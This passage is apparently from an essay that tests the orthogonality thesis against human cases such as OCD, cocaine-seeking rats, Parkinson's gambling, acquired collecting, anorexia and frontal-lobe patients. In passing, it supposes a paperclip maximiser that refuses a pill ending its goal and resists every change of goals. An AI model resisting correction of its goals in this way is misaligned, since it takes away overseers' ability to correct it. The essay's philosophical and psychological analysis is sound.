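People have long believed that OCD is linked to unusual intelligence. Blaschke (2017), in *Texas State researcher dispels 115-year-old myth propagated by Freud*, reports that the psychologist Amitai Abramovitch and his colleagues traced the belief to the French physician Pierre Janet in 1903. Sigmund Freud made it widely known in 1909, and the television detective Monk has perpetuated it.

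Abramovitch and his colleagues tested the belief with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. They found 98 studies that reported IQ scores for people with OCD and people without a psychiatric disorder. These studies provided 55 comparisons of verbal IQ, which depends on skills such as vocabulary, and 13 of performance IQ, which is measured with tasks such as copying patterns with blocks. Another 40 comparisons were of full-scale IQ, which combines the two, for a total of 108.

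The patients scored slightly lower on verbal and full-scale IQ and moderately lower on performance IQ. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations (about 3 IQ points) small and one of about 0.5 (about 7.5 points) medium. The patients' average scores were still in the normal range.

The larger gap in performance IQ may reflect speed more than reasoning. Many performance tasks are timed, so someone who checks every block before moving on will lose points even if they get the pattern right. Abramovitch and his colleagues suggested that slowness might explain much of the overall difference, and Blaschke reports their advice that future assessments should concentrate on verbal IQ. The moderate gap in performance IQ is based on just 13 comparisons.

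Differences in background may matter too. *Atypical neurocognitive functioning in children and adolescents with obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD)* compared 110 young patients with 83 other young people. The patients averaged 99.0 on an index of general ability, close to the population average of 100, while the comparison group averaged 106.6. The gap therefore mostly reflects a comparison group that scored above average. That group's parents also had about one more year of education.

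OCD doesn't seem to require high intelligence or make people brilliant, and it doesn't make them unintelligent either. A stranger who guessed the IQ of the man with the cooker by watching him would probably guess much too low.

### Planning, memory and flexibility

IQ is only one measure of ability. Kashyap and Abramovitch (2021), in *Neuropsychological Research in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, averaged the results of several meta-analyses of more specific tests. Adults with OCD did worse than healthy people on all of them, by these amounts:

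| Ability | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.33 |
| Verbal memory | 0.39 |
| Switching between rules | 0.42 |
| Processing speed | 0.48 |
| Holding back a response | 0.49 |
| Planning | 0.59 |
| Non-verbal memory | 0.75 |

Despite these differences, the scores of patients and healthy people overlap a lot. If planning scores follow a bell curve, about 28% of patients plan better than the average healthy person. Kashyap and Abramovitch say that differences of this size fall short of what specialists normally call an impairment. They also point out that people with other psychiatric disorders show very similar deficits, so we may learn little about compulsions in particular from these results.

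The tests may not measure everyday competence very well either. In the usual planning test, people move beads or discs into a given arrangement while following rules, which is very different from planning a holiday. Patients do badly at redrawing a complicated figure from memory, yet in one study their everyday memory was as good as other people's. Some patients report that anxiety and obsessive thoughts distract them during testing. For example, a patient who is worrying about whether the beads are contaminated has less attention for the task.

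Inflexibility would be the most important deficit here, because a person who keeps repeating a useless act seems unable to change course. But many tests of flexibility also require memory and attention. *Rigidly Applied Rules?* (2018), a meta-analysis, challenges the idea that inflexibility is a marker of OCD. According to Kashyap and Abramovitch, it separated the scores that depend on switching between rules from other scores on the same tests, and found no evidence of a deficit in switching.

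Insight doesn't seem to depend on this kind of flexibility. *Executive functions and insight in OCD* cites a 2009 study in which patients with different levels of insight did about equally well on a card-sorting test that requires noticing when the rule has changed. Results in this field often conflict, so a single comparison isn't conclusive.

### Carrying on after the reward has gone

The most relevant experiments test whether people change what they do when it stops being worth doing. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions, which people choose for their expected outcome, from habits, which a familiar cue triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. For example, someone who has just moved house may drive to her old address after work because a familiar junction triggers the turn, even though she knows where she lives now.

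To distinguish goal-directed actions from habits, experimenters train people to earn something and then make it worthless. People should then stop if the action is goal-directed but continue if it is a habit. Claire Gillan and colleagues ran this test on OCD patients in 2011. According to Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, the patients learned to give the rewarded responses as well as healthy people did. But when Gillan and colleagues told both groups that some outcomes were now worthless, the patients kept responding for them more often than the healthy people did.

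This resembles a compulsion on a small scale, but it may reflect incomplete learning rather than an inability to act on what was learned. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome, and someone who doesn't know that the left button earns the worthless prize has no reason to stop pressing it.

Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, found a clearer gap between knowing and doing. In this kind of experiment, the reward at first depends on pressing a button, and then stops depending on it. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* reports that the patients said they were aware that the connection had weakened, but were still worse than other people at changing their behaviour. In this respect they resemble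 the driver at the junction and Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

### A game with two choices

*Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control* (Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues, 2016) reports online experiments with much larger groups, one of 548 Americans and another of 1,413. The participants were members of the public, not diagnosed patients, and reported their symptoms in questionnaires.

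The participants also played a game for small sums of money. In each of 200 rounds, they made two choices:

1. They chose between two abstract pictures. One led to a blue screen 70% of the time and an orange screen 30% of the time, and the other did the reverse.
2. They chose between two more pictures on the coloured screen. Each had some chance of paying 25 cents, and that chance drifted up and down during the game.

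Suppose you choose the picture that usually leads to blue, land on orange by chance, and win. If you repeat whatever was rewarded, you will choose the same picture again. But if you have learned where each picture usually leads, you will choose the other one, because it is more likely to take you back to orange. Gillan and colleagues call the second strategy "model-based", because it uses a model of what leads to what, and treat its use as a measure of goal-directed control.

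In the first experiment, model-based choice was 14% weaker for each standard deviation increase in OCD questionnaire score. Depression and anxiety made no clear difference. The OCD result only just reached the usual standard of statistical significance, and it fell short when Gillan and colleagues reanalysed the data with a more elaborate model of learning. But the link appeared again in both analyses of the larger experiment. Impulsivity and symptoms of eating disorders and alcohol addiction were also associated with weaker model-based choice.

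Gillan and colleagues then looked for patterns in the answers to all 209 questions. One group of symptoms, which they called "Compulsive Behavior and Intrusive Thought", spanned several of the usual diagnoses. Model-based choice was 17% weaker for each standard deviation increase on this scale, so someone two standard deviations above average would be about a third less model-based than the average person.

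These results are adjusted for age, gender and IQ, so the link isn't just a difference in intelligence. People with higher IQs tended to be more model-based, though, which suggests that goal-directed control and intelligence are related. Weak goal-directed control also can't be enough to produce compulsions, because older people were less model-based than younger people but reported fewer symptoms on every questionnaire.

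*Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* reports a study of 285 people diagnosed with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or both. Those with an OCD diagnosis were no worse at goal-directed planning than those without one. People who described themselves as more compulsive were worse at it, whatever their diagnosis, and once the researchers accounted for this, the effect of an OCD diagnosis was close to zero.

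### Habit or fear

In 2000, the neuroscientists Ann Graybiel and Scott Rauch proposed that compulsions are habits. *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* explains that they noticed an overlap between the brain regions involved in OCD and those then thought to control habits. On this theory, a compulsion may come before the worry associated with it. Gillan and colleagues suggest, for example, that someone who keeps feeling an urge to wash might infer that they must be afraid of germs.

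The game with the coloured screens doesn't test this theory directly. It measures how much people plan, and Gillan and colleagues say that it doesn't seem to detect slowly formed habits. Compulsions could come from weak planning, which lets ordinary habits control behaviour, or from unusually strong habits. Schulz and Scheuber treat these as rival accounts and report that de Wit and colleagues tried five times, without success, to create habits in healthy people through very long training. De Wit and colleagues took this as evidence for weak goal-directed control rather than excessive habit. But even a long laboratory task may be too short to reproduce the effects of twenty years of washing.

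The two accounts may also be compatible. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* suggests that weak goal-directed control allows people to fall back on habit. But *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance of goal-directed and habitual behaviours in OCD* notes that patients seem to rely too much on the brain systems for goal-directed behaviour in some tasks where people learn without realising it, which is harder to reconcile with this explanation.

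Cognitive-behavioural therapists usually explain compulsions without appealing to habit. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* describes their view that a compulsion has a concrete goal, such as avoiding harm. A man who checks the cooker is trying to prevent a fire, and he checks again because he still doesn't feel safe. Many patients explain their own behaviour this way, although a defender of the habit theory would reply that they are making up the reason afterwards.

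The analogy has a problem whichever side is right. If compulsions are habits, the man's thirtieth check serves no goal. If fear drives them, he is checking for the sake of safety, which is a very ordinary goal. Either way, he lacks the bizarre final goal that makes the paperclip maximiser interesting.

### Caplan's gun

In a 2006 article, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that most mental illnesses are "extreme preferences, not constraining diseases" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Scott Alexander and others on mental illness*, 2020). The article was inspired by the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who thought that psychiatry stigmatised people with unusual preferences. If Caplan is right, OCD might be much better evidence about the maximiser, since the patient would be a capable agent who wanted something odd.

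Economists explain what people do by their preferences and their constraints. You might not own a Ferrari because you don't want one, or because you can't afford one. Caplan thinks that a paralysed woman doesn't run marathons because of a constraint, but that an alcoholic keeps drinking because of a preference. He says that strange preferences usually explain strange behaviour better than illness does, but that he isn't claiming mental illness is a false category.

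In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan offers a "Gun-to-the-Head Test" for doubtful cases. If pointing a gun at an alcoholic makes him stop drinking, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. If he keeps drinking, he probably can't stop. By this test, a woman who would stop washing her hands to save her life prefers to wash them.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander has answered Caplan several times. His Slate Star Codex post *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015) compares Alice, who has depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, with Bob, who has flu. Both want to work hard but are in bed. Caplan attributes Alice's problem to preference and Bob's to constraint, although they behave in much the same way while Bob is ill.

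Caplan replied that flu does impose constraints, since he can't lift as much weight when he is ill. Alexander answered in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020) that being able to lift less isn't why people mind having flu. When he had shingles, he itched and scratched so much that it embarrassed him. He would have stopped if someone had held a gun to his head, so by Caplan's test shingles gave him a preference for scratching. People with migraines would also go to a loud, bright party if the alternative was death.

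Alexander divides preferences into goals, which a person endorses having, and urges, which they would rather not have. If a ray from a machine gave Caplan an almost irresistible urge to slap his own face, he wouldn't enjoy slapping himself or think it was a good idea, and he would want to find the machine and destroy it. Alexander says some cases of OCD seem a lot like this, though he accepts that some patients believe their rituals are necessary.

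He also explains why threatening someone with a gun can change their behavior. In one of his examples, a woman wants to go to her child's wedding with a strength of 100, but a migraine makes her want to stay in a dark room with a strength of 200, so she stays. If somebody threatens to shoot her unless she goes, her fear of death adds 9,999 to the strength of her desire to go, so she goes. This doesn't show that she could have gone without the threat.

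Another objection is that preferences gradually become constraints. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander imagines that he can usually run 5 kilometres, and that a demon keeps threatening to kill him unless he runs further. He manages 6, then 7, then 7.1, and collapses before 7.2. Caplan would have to say that Alexander preferred not to run the first 7.1 kilometres and was unable to run the rest, although the difficulty was of the same kind throughout and only increased.

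Caplan replies that borderline cases don't invalidate a distinction that works for careers, houses and religions. He adds that people often wish they had different preferences, and that this doesn't make them ill. He bets that most gay teenagers would take a pill that ended their same-sex attraction, and asks whether Alexander would call them sick. He also points out that regret is a convenient way to avoid blame.

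### A pill instead of a gun

Caplan's question about the pill is a good objection to defining disease as an unwanted desire. Alexander largely accepts it, since he says that drawing the boundaries of disease always involves value judgements. To compare a patient with the paperclip maximiser, we only need to know what each of them wants, and the gun-to-the-head test isn't much help with that.

A woman with OCD who can stop washing at gunpoint understands the threat and controls her hands, so she has more command of herself than someone having a seizure. But the gun test doesn't distinguish Frankfurt's willing addict from his unwilling one, since both would drop the drug. A paperclip maximiser would also pass, because it would pause for an hour if we credibly threatened to melt every paperclip on earth unless it did.

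More threats wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result already covers what an agent would do in every situation, including under threat. We need some assumption about how the agent's behaviour or words relate to its goals. It seems safe to assume that people who seek treatment, pay for it and put up with its side effects usually want to get better. Alexander says that about 95% of psychiatric outpatients are there by choice, though his figure covers all disorders.

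Suppose a pill could remove an urge and do nothing else. The typical OCD patient would take it. A gay teenager might take one because other people are cruel to him. He needn't be ill to do so, but his desires would conflict with something else he wants. The paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that ended its interest in paperclips, for the same reason it resists every other change of goal.

### Comparing the patient with the maximiser

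The personality disorder is in some ways a closer match to the maximiser, so it belongs in the comparison:

| | Paperclip maximiser | Typical person with OCD | Person with the personality disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the aim | Endorses it | Thinks the compulsion excessive | Usually endorses it |
| Point of the repeated act | More paperclips | Safety or relief, or none if it is a habit | Order or perfection |
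| When the act stops working | Does something else | Often carries on | Often carries on |
| Other final goals | None | Many | Many |
| Ability | Superhuman by definition | In the normal range | Varies |

The first row matters because conflict is one way that a compulsion reduces competence. The man with the cooker wants to get to work, but he spends the morning defeating his own plan. The maximiser has nothing it would rather do. So the damage OCD does to people's lives isn't evidence that an obsessive goal would damage the maximiser's plans.

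The third row matters even more, because competence is largely a matter of adjusting one's means. If the maximiser found that inspecting a factory gate again produced no extra paperclips, it would stop. A patient may know that the thirtieth check adds nothing and still go back. The contrast isn't absolute, since a patient may be very resourceful in arranging her day around taps she trusts, but she can't easily question whether she needs them.

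OCD is therefore weak evidence about the maximiser for either side. The link between compulsivity and poor planning is modest and may come from habits that a planning machine wouldn't have, so it gives Pinker little reason to think that fixation makes an agent stupid. The patients' intelligence doesn't give Bostrom's supporters proof that intelligence survives a worthless goal either, because OCD involves a fear or a habit that most patients would be glad to lose, which is different from having a worthless goal.

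### Machines that would fit

Some machines would be much more like a person with OCD. A warehouse robot might have one part that plans and another that has learned through long repetition to turn left at a red door. Suppose the manager moves the stock to new shelves, and the planner correctly works out that no stock remains behind the red door. If the robot still turns left every time, it has something like a compulsion. Engineers would be right to call it less competent than a robot that went to the new shelves.

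Schulz and Scheuber describe how to test for this in an artificial agent. Experimenters would train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length, make the reward worthless, and see which copies carried on responding. They would also check whether each copy knew which response earned which reward, and then switch off the pathway from cue to response, if they could find it. If only the copy with long training carried on, and it knew which response earned which reward but stopped once the pathway was off, its problem would be excessive habit. If both copies carried on, knew little about the rewards and weren't helped by switching off the pathway, their problem would be weak goal-directed control. Either result would show that one kind of fault is enough to produce the behaviour in that machine, but it wouldn't show that people with OCD have the same fault.

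A chatbot that complained of compulsions would be weaker evidence, since it has learned from text in which people complain of theirs. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced similar states in them. None of the studies of machines trained on text included a test to rule out that the machine was just continuing the sort of text it had read. Language models classified the studies for this review, though two models from different companies agreed on 41 of the 43.

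If fear explains compulsions better than habit does, Armstrong's machine is a closer match for OCD than the warehouse robot. Its intelligent part makes paperclips only because a monitor punishes it when there are too few, much as a patient washes to get rid of dread. Unlike the robot, this machine could be excellent at planning. It would probably accept an engineer's offer to remove the monitor.

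## Altered desires with intact intellect

Most people with OCD want ordinary things such as safety, so studying them reveals little about whether a strange desire can occur in an otherwise sound mind. French doctors debated this question in the nineteenth century. Philippe Pinel described asylum patients who had violent impulses although their reasoning seemed sound. His pupil Étienne Esquirol used the term "monomania" for madness confined to one idea or impulse. A person with monomania might feel driven to set fire to barns and still keep accurate accounts for his employer.

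Jean-Pierre Falret, a student of Esquirol, argued in 1854 that monomania didn't exist. He thought that doctors who reported a single mad idea hadn't watched the patient closely enough to see wider disturbances. Doctors gradually stopped using the term, but Falret's objection still applies to modern cases. If we say that someone's desires have changed but their abilities haven't, we need to know how their abilities were tested, because a short test can miss a large problem.

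The ideal case would be someone who suddenly acquired a bizarre final goal, was happy to have it, and pursued it as skilfully as they had pursued anything before. Each case below comes close in some respect, but none fits completely.

### Puzzles for cocaine

Häggström's heroin addict stole from his mother, which takes little planning, but many real addicts have a harder task. Every day they have to find money, a seller and a price they can afford. Someone who acted purely from habit would be bad at this, because what worked yesterday may not work today.

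Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Are cocaine-seeking “habits” necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?*, tested whether rats could develop something like addiction without forming a habit of seeking the drug. They first taught 34 male rats to give themselves cocaine by pressing a lever. Then they withdrew the lever and made the rats solve a puzzle to get it back. Each cage had a wheel, a second lever and a hole for the rat's nose. On the fifteenth day, for example, the solution was:

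1. Press the second lever exactly four times, until a tone sounds.
2. Turn the wheel twice, until the tone sounds again.
3. Press the cocaine lever, which has now slid out and will stay for five minutes.

If the rat pressed a fifth time in the first step, or put its nose in the hole, it had to start over. After each five minutes of cocaine, the rat had to wait 25 minutes before it could try again. It had up to ten turns a day and faced a new puzzle every day for 20 days.

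The rats became more accurate during each day, but the improvement did not carry over to the next. Even late in the day, only about 45% of their responses were correct. They couldn't have been following a fixed routine, because no routine would have worked for long. When the experimenters switched off the tones for a few rats, those rats made far fewer attempts, which suggests they had been paying attention to the results of their actions.

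The rats still came to behave somewhat like addicts. They took more cocaine as the weeks passed and would work harder to get it. Singer and colleagues classed five of the 15 rats that completed all the tests as prone to addiction because they were unusual in at least two of three ways: how hard they worked for cocaine, how far they tolerated electric shocks that came with it, and how long they kept pressing the lever after it had stopped working. Before the puzzles began, these five had been no keener on the drug than the other ten.

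When getting cocaine required almost no effort, the rats took about as much as they had before the puzzles. Singer and colleagues suggest, while calling the idea highly speculative, that the rats had come to want the drug more without liking it more. If so, repeated exposure had strengthened their desire for cocaine without the rats learning anything new about how good it was.

Singer and colleagues did not test whether rats would keep working for cocaine once it had been made worthless, which is the usual test for a habit. They ran that test only on 12 other rats, which had solved similar puzzles for banana-flavoured pellets and tried less hard once they had eaten their fill. A rat that failed for 10 or 15 minutes also got the lever after its next response, so it could get the lever through persistence, without skill.

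Other experimenters do find a link between compulsion and habit. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* reports one. *Incentive Cocaine‐Seeking Habits and Their Compulsive Manifestation* describes training nearly opposite to the puzzles. For 21 sessions, the rats pressed the same lever for 15 minutes at a time to earn cocaine, with a cue after every tenth press, so they very likely formed a habit. These findings are compatible with the puzzle experiment, because habits may make an addiction worse even if an addiction can develop without them.

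The puzzles tested persistence and learning within a single day, not whether cocaine had made the rats worse at solving problems. A sequence of six movements is also far simpler than anything a human addict has to plan. But an animal with an excessive desire can clearly keep adjusting how it pursues what it wants, which many patients with OCD find difficult.

### Gambling on Parkinson's drugs

Drugs can also change what people want. Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and motivation. Many patients take dopamine agonists, which mimic dopamine. Some of these patients develop powerful urges to gamble, shop, eat or have sex, even if they never had such problems before.

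For *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2010), Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. They found that 13.6% had at least one of four problems: compulsive shopping (5.7%), problem gambling (5.0%), binge eating (4.3%) and compulsive sexual behaviour (3.5%). Among patients taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had at least one, compared with 6.9% of the others.

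Suppose a retired headmaster who has never placed a bet starts taking a dopamine agonist, and within a year he loses his savings on slot machines. His doctor then lowers the dose, and the urge fades. Neither change came from hearing a good argument about gambling, so the drug seems to have altered his desire directly rather than by changing his beliefs.

A survey of patients at one point in time can't prove that agonists cause gambling, since patients who take them may differ from other patients in ways that also affect gambling. But doctors have often seen the urges begin after a patient starts the drug and fade after the patient stops, so the drug is probably a cause. Even so, most patients on agonists had none of the four problems.

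The survey recorded symptoms and prescriptions but didn't test reasoning or planning, so it doesn't show whether the headmaster's intellect is intact. He may want to gamble more than he used to, but he may also have become worse at judging the odds or at resisting an impulse. His wife would see the same empty bank account whichever of these had changed. He may also hate what he is doing, which would make him much more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict than like a paperclip maximiser.

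### Collecting after brain damage

Some people with brain damage accumulate useless objects, as the paperclip maximiser does. *A neural basis for collecting behaviour in humans* (Anderson, Damasio and Damasio, 2005) studied 86 people with localised brain damage. None had a history of psychiatric illness or had collected abnormally before the damage. A close relative of each patient filled in a questionnaire about collecting.

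Thirteen of the 86 patients had started to fill their homes with useless things. They carried on although it disrupted their lives and other people tried to stop them. All 13 had damage to the mesial frontal region, the inner surface of the front of the brain, where the two halves face each other. The collectors did no worse than the other patients on tests of forming new memories and of executive functions, which include planning and switching between tasks.

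That result is close to what Esquirol would have hoped for, but the patients who didn't collect also had brain damage, so the comparison can't show that either group's intellect was intact. It does show that patients who collect abnormally needn't have worse memory or planning than other patients with brain damage, or at least not worse by enough to detect among 13 people.

The collectors' goal may not have been new either. Anderson and colleagues suggest that older, deeper parts of the brain give us a tendency to acquire things, and that the frontal region normally adjusts it to our circumstances. Damage to that region would then leave the tendency unchecked. A man who brings home broken umbrellas every day might have the same tendency to acquire things as everyone else.

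These patients also took things indiscriminately, whereas a maximiser wants one kind of object and ignores everything else. In *Forced collectionism after orbitofrontal damage*, Volle, Beato and colleagues (2002) describe a patient closer to a maximiser, who collected only household electrical appliances after damage to both sides of the front of the brain. They call the collecting "involuntary" and irrepressible, but also goal-directed and selective, and contrast it with the usual pattern after frontal damage, in which patients seize whatever is nearby without a plan.

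Someone who wants only toasters and vacuum cleaners has to find them, get hold of them and carry them home, so an abnormal desire can organise a fairly complicated series of actions. But the word "involuntary" suggests a compulsion, which the maximiser doesn't have, and we can't learn from a single patient how often such a desire leaves someone's abilities unharmed.

Most people who hoard have no brain injury. *Diogenes syndrome in dementia* distinguishes hoarding that follows frontal lobe damage from hoarding disorder, in which people are distressed at throwing things away, and from collecting in OCD, which is often driven by fear. About 2.5% of people have hoarding disorder, according to *Reduced resting-state functional connectivity between insula and inferior frontal gyrus*. Many have little insight into how hoarding affects their lives. People with the disorder may also have trouble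 with memory, attention and making efficient choices. This is evidence for Falret's view, because their odd attachment to objects seems to come with wider difficulties, though it isn't clear which causes which.

### Anorexia and decision-making capacity

Gibbard's coherent anorexic, who would rather starve than lose her figure, is imaginary. Tan, Hope and Stewart (2003) interviewed ten real patients, all female and aged 13 to 21, for *Competence to refuse treatment in anorexia nervosa*. They wanted to know whether such patients had the mental capacity to decide about their own treatment, because doctors in many countries can overrule patients who lack it.

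They used a standard interview that tests whether a patient can understand the information about her illness and treatment, appreciate that it applies to her, reason about the options, and state a choice. For example, someone who thought food had no effect on weight would do badly on understanding, and someone who understood the risk of heart failure but was sure her own heart was immune would do badly on appreciation.

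The patients generally did well, but what they said about their values worried Tan and her colleagues. Being thin had become more important to some of them than health, friends or schoolwork. One patient didn't want to die but said that losing weight had mattered more to her. She could have repeated everything the doctor had told her about the danger and then refused to eat.

Tan and her colleagues argue that values arising from an illness may undermine a person's capacity to decide, even if she passes the capacity interview. Critics worry that doctors could then override anyone whose values they disliked. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion also values something above staying alive, and most doctors accept that refusal. The supposed difference is that the values of a patient with anorexia came from her illness and may disappear when she recovers. Her goal is corrupted, and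 the dispute is about whether a goal's history can invalidate a well-reasoned choice.

These patients come closer to the perfect case than gamblers and hoarders do, because some of them endorse what they want, and the interview tested their reasoning about the very thing they wanted. But the interview is about medical decisions and doesn't measure intelligence or the ability to plan over months. Starvation can also make it harder to concentrate, and ten young patients are too few to show what is typical.

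Thinness may not have been a final goal for them either. One patient may want to be thin because it makes her feel in control of her life, and another because she is terrified of being fat. Many also want to get better, at least some of the time. A girl who wants to be thin, to go to university and to stop upsetting her parents has a much more complicated set of goals than a paperclip maximiser.

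### The accountant who lost his judgement

Some brain injuries leave people with terrible judgement even though they still score well on intelligence tests. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) review patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. In early reports of such patients, standard tests showed little or no loss of intellect that could explain their bad behaviour.

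Researchers call the best-known of these patients EVR. Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, describe him as a successful 35-year-old accountant whose personality began to change. Surgeons removed a large tumour that was pressing on both frontal lobes, and three months later he went back to work. He then left his job to go into a building business with a man his firm had dismissed, and lost all his savings. Several later employers fired him, generally because he was late and disorganised. His wife left him, and a second marriage also ended in divorce. He moved in with his parents and tried to persuade a wealthy woman to marry him and back a luxury travel company.

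His manners and basic skills remained good, and he did well on ordinary intelligence tests. But deciding where to have dinner could take him hours. He compared the seating, menu and management of each restaurant, drove round to see how busy they were, and still couldn't choose.

EVR is not a good example of intact intelligence with defective goals, though a supporter of the orthogonality thesis might want to cite him as one. He still had ordinary goals, such as money, a career and a wife, but he had become bad at achieving them. His competence had fallen a long way, and the tests did not detect it.

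Eslinger and Damásio, who described the case in 1985, reported impaired motivation and social behaviour. They saw nothing like it in other patients with damage higher up or further to the side of the frontal lobes. Damásio later proposed that feelings normally mark some options as attractive and others as alarming before we reason about them. Without those feelings, EVR could spend all evening listing a restaurant's good and bad points and still not decide.

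Loring and Meador also describe K. M., who lost part of his frontal lobes but did not end up like EVR. He had violent moods and severe epilepsy after fracturing his skull at 16. When he was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of both frontal lobes. K. M.'s IQ rose from 83 to 94, though he took a different version of the test the second time. He became pleasant and popular, managed his money and served in the army. Penfield had removed tissue that was already damaged and causing seizures, so K. M. may have lost little working tissue. Even so, his case is a reason not to assume that a large frontal injury will ruin a person's judgement.

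The case of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman, shows how hard it can be to tell a changed desire from a damaged ability. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of his head. His doctor, John Harlow, reported that Gage's memory was perfect but that he could no longer estimate sizes or sums of money accurately. Harlow also noted that Gage wouldn't accept $1,000 for a few pebbles he had picked up from a river bed. Gage may have developed a bizarre desire to keep the pebbles, or he may just not have grasped how much $1,000 was.

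Another doctor, Henry Bigelow, examined Gage and pronounced him "quite recovered" in body and mind. Loring and Meador report that 14 articles in American medical journals mentioned Gage before Harlow published a fuller account in 1868. Eleven of them relied on Bigelow, and none described any change in Gage's behaviour. But Gage's employers noticed that he kept making plans and dropping them, and they refused to take him back as foreman.

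*Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, by Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues, describes a patient called PG who had few wants left after an infection destroyed much of the front of her brain and parts of the temporal lobes. The only things she did on her own initiative were eating and playing games. She was also inattentive, and swung between impulsiveness and apathy. Her narrow interests didn't make her good at pursuing them, but the damage was so extensive that it may have separately narrowed her interests and impaired her ability to pursue them.

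### The case that thinking needs values

EVR's case suggests that competence takes more than reasoning, because a person also has to care which option is better. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues more generally that human intelligence is a closely connected system that includes emotions, desires and common sense. She doubts that anyone could separate out a pure intelligence and give it any goal they liked, so she finds it implausible that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack the common sense that goes with human motives.

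In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) gives this view a biological basis. He begins with the fact that living things have to keep themselves alive. An animal that swallowed every berry it found would soon be dead, so evolution gave animals a sense of taste that makes them spit out bitter ones. The taste acts in advance of natural selection, stopping the animal from eating the poison before it can kill. Such tastes, pains and fears are simple values, and they are also predictions, since a bitter taste is a sort of warning that the berry will make you ill. Heylighen thinks that perception and reasoning evolved together with these values to serve the same purpose, and that evolved intelligence is therefore "inherently value-laden".

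He then argues that this is more than an accident of evolution:

1. In any realistic situation, an agent could do far more things than it has time to consider.
2. It therefore has to ignore nearly all of them.
3. To know what to ignore, it needs values that pick out what is relevant.
4. One rigid goal can't do this, so a flexible agent needs many values, each suited to different circumstances.

His first example is chess. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns in a game, there are 30^60 possible games, or about 4 × 10^88, which is too many for any computer to examine. The real world is even harder to search, because nobody can list everything that might happen next.

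A paperclip maximiser that tried to remove every obstacle would have to consider rust, termites, lightning, burrowing rodents and nesting birds. It would need a plan for each, and the plans would interfere with one another. Replacing wooden beams with metal ones, for example, would stop the termites but increase the risk of rust. Heylighen concludes that a machine obsessed with one goal would be less creative and less adaptable, even in pursuit of that goal. People manage better because their values compete. If a man creeping towards a deer hears a twig snap behind him, his fear overrules his hunger.

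Heylighen's argument is stronger than Pinker's remark about stupid machines because it identifies something useful that the maximiser supposedly lacks. In its payment argument, about aliens who reward us for every paperclip, Arbital asks critics to identify such a thing.

### Needing some values and needing good ones

The human owner of a paperclip factory has to deal with rust, termites and birds, just as a paperclip maximiser would. Owners look at the roof when it leaks and call somebody when they see droppings, without listing every possible obstacle in advance. They are guided by values such as a dislike of rust, but these values are instrumental. An owner who gave up making paperclips and took up painting would stop worrying about damp in the wire store. A paperclip maximiser could also dislike rust because it interferes with making paperclips, and could pay attention to it at the same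 moments as a human owner.

Chess programs already work like this. They give each position a rough score, which might depend on how many pieces each side has left and how safe the kings are, and concentrate on the promising moves instead of examining 4 × 10^88 games. These scores are values in Heylighen's sense, and all of them serve the single goal of winning. Heylighen accepts that rules of thumb can make such searches manageable, but points out that each usually works for only one kind of problem. An agent in the open world would need a great many of them and would have to know when to use each.

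There may be some limit to how simple a capable agent's goals can be. A paperclip maximiser that had to calculate every time whether noticing rust would lead to more paperclips would have little time left to make them. It might work better if it valued curiosity and caution for their own sake, as people do, so a real maximiser might need several final goals. But if its desire for paperclips far outweighed the others, it would be about as alarming as Bostrom's single-goal version.

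Heylighen's account also gives no reason to think that the values that make an agent intelligent are good ones. He says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and that an instinct for dominance helps explain why history is full of coups and poisonings. Someone who plans to poison a Roman emperor has to notice who tastes the food, which guard drinks and which senator can keep a secret. He is intelligent partly because his ambition, though a terrible value, directs his attention to these things and away from irrelevant ones, such as the mosaics on the floor.

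EVR's case has the same limit. No option seemed to matter more to him than any other. An agent with harmful goals needs to weigh its options as much as one with good goals does. So EVR's case may show that an agent can't choose well unless some options matter more to it than others, but it doesn't show which options have to matter.

Mitchell's point is harder to answer if intelligence requires particular human values. A child learns to talk by spending years with people who matter to her. If she had no interest in pleasing them or being understood, she might learn much less. Some fairly good values, such as affection and trust, could be part of how people become intelligent, much as Railton suggested about moral sensitivity. Whether a machine would need them too depends on how it learns.

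### Abilities that came before the change

None of the human cases tests that last possibility. The collectors had grown up with ordinary interests before the injury, and the patients with Parkinson's disease had lived ordinary lives for decades before they started taking the drugs. Even the youngest patients with anorexia had learned to read, argue and make friends before they became preoccupied with being thin. At most, these cases show that people can keep abilities they acquired while they wanted other things.

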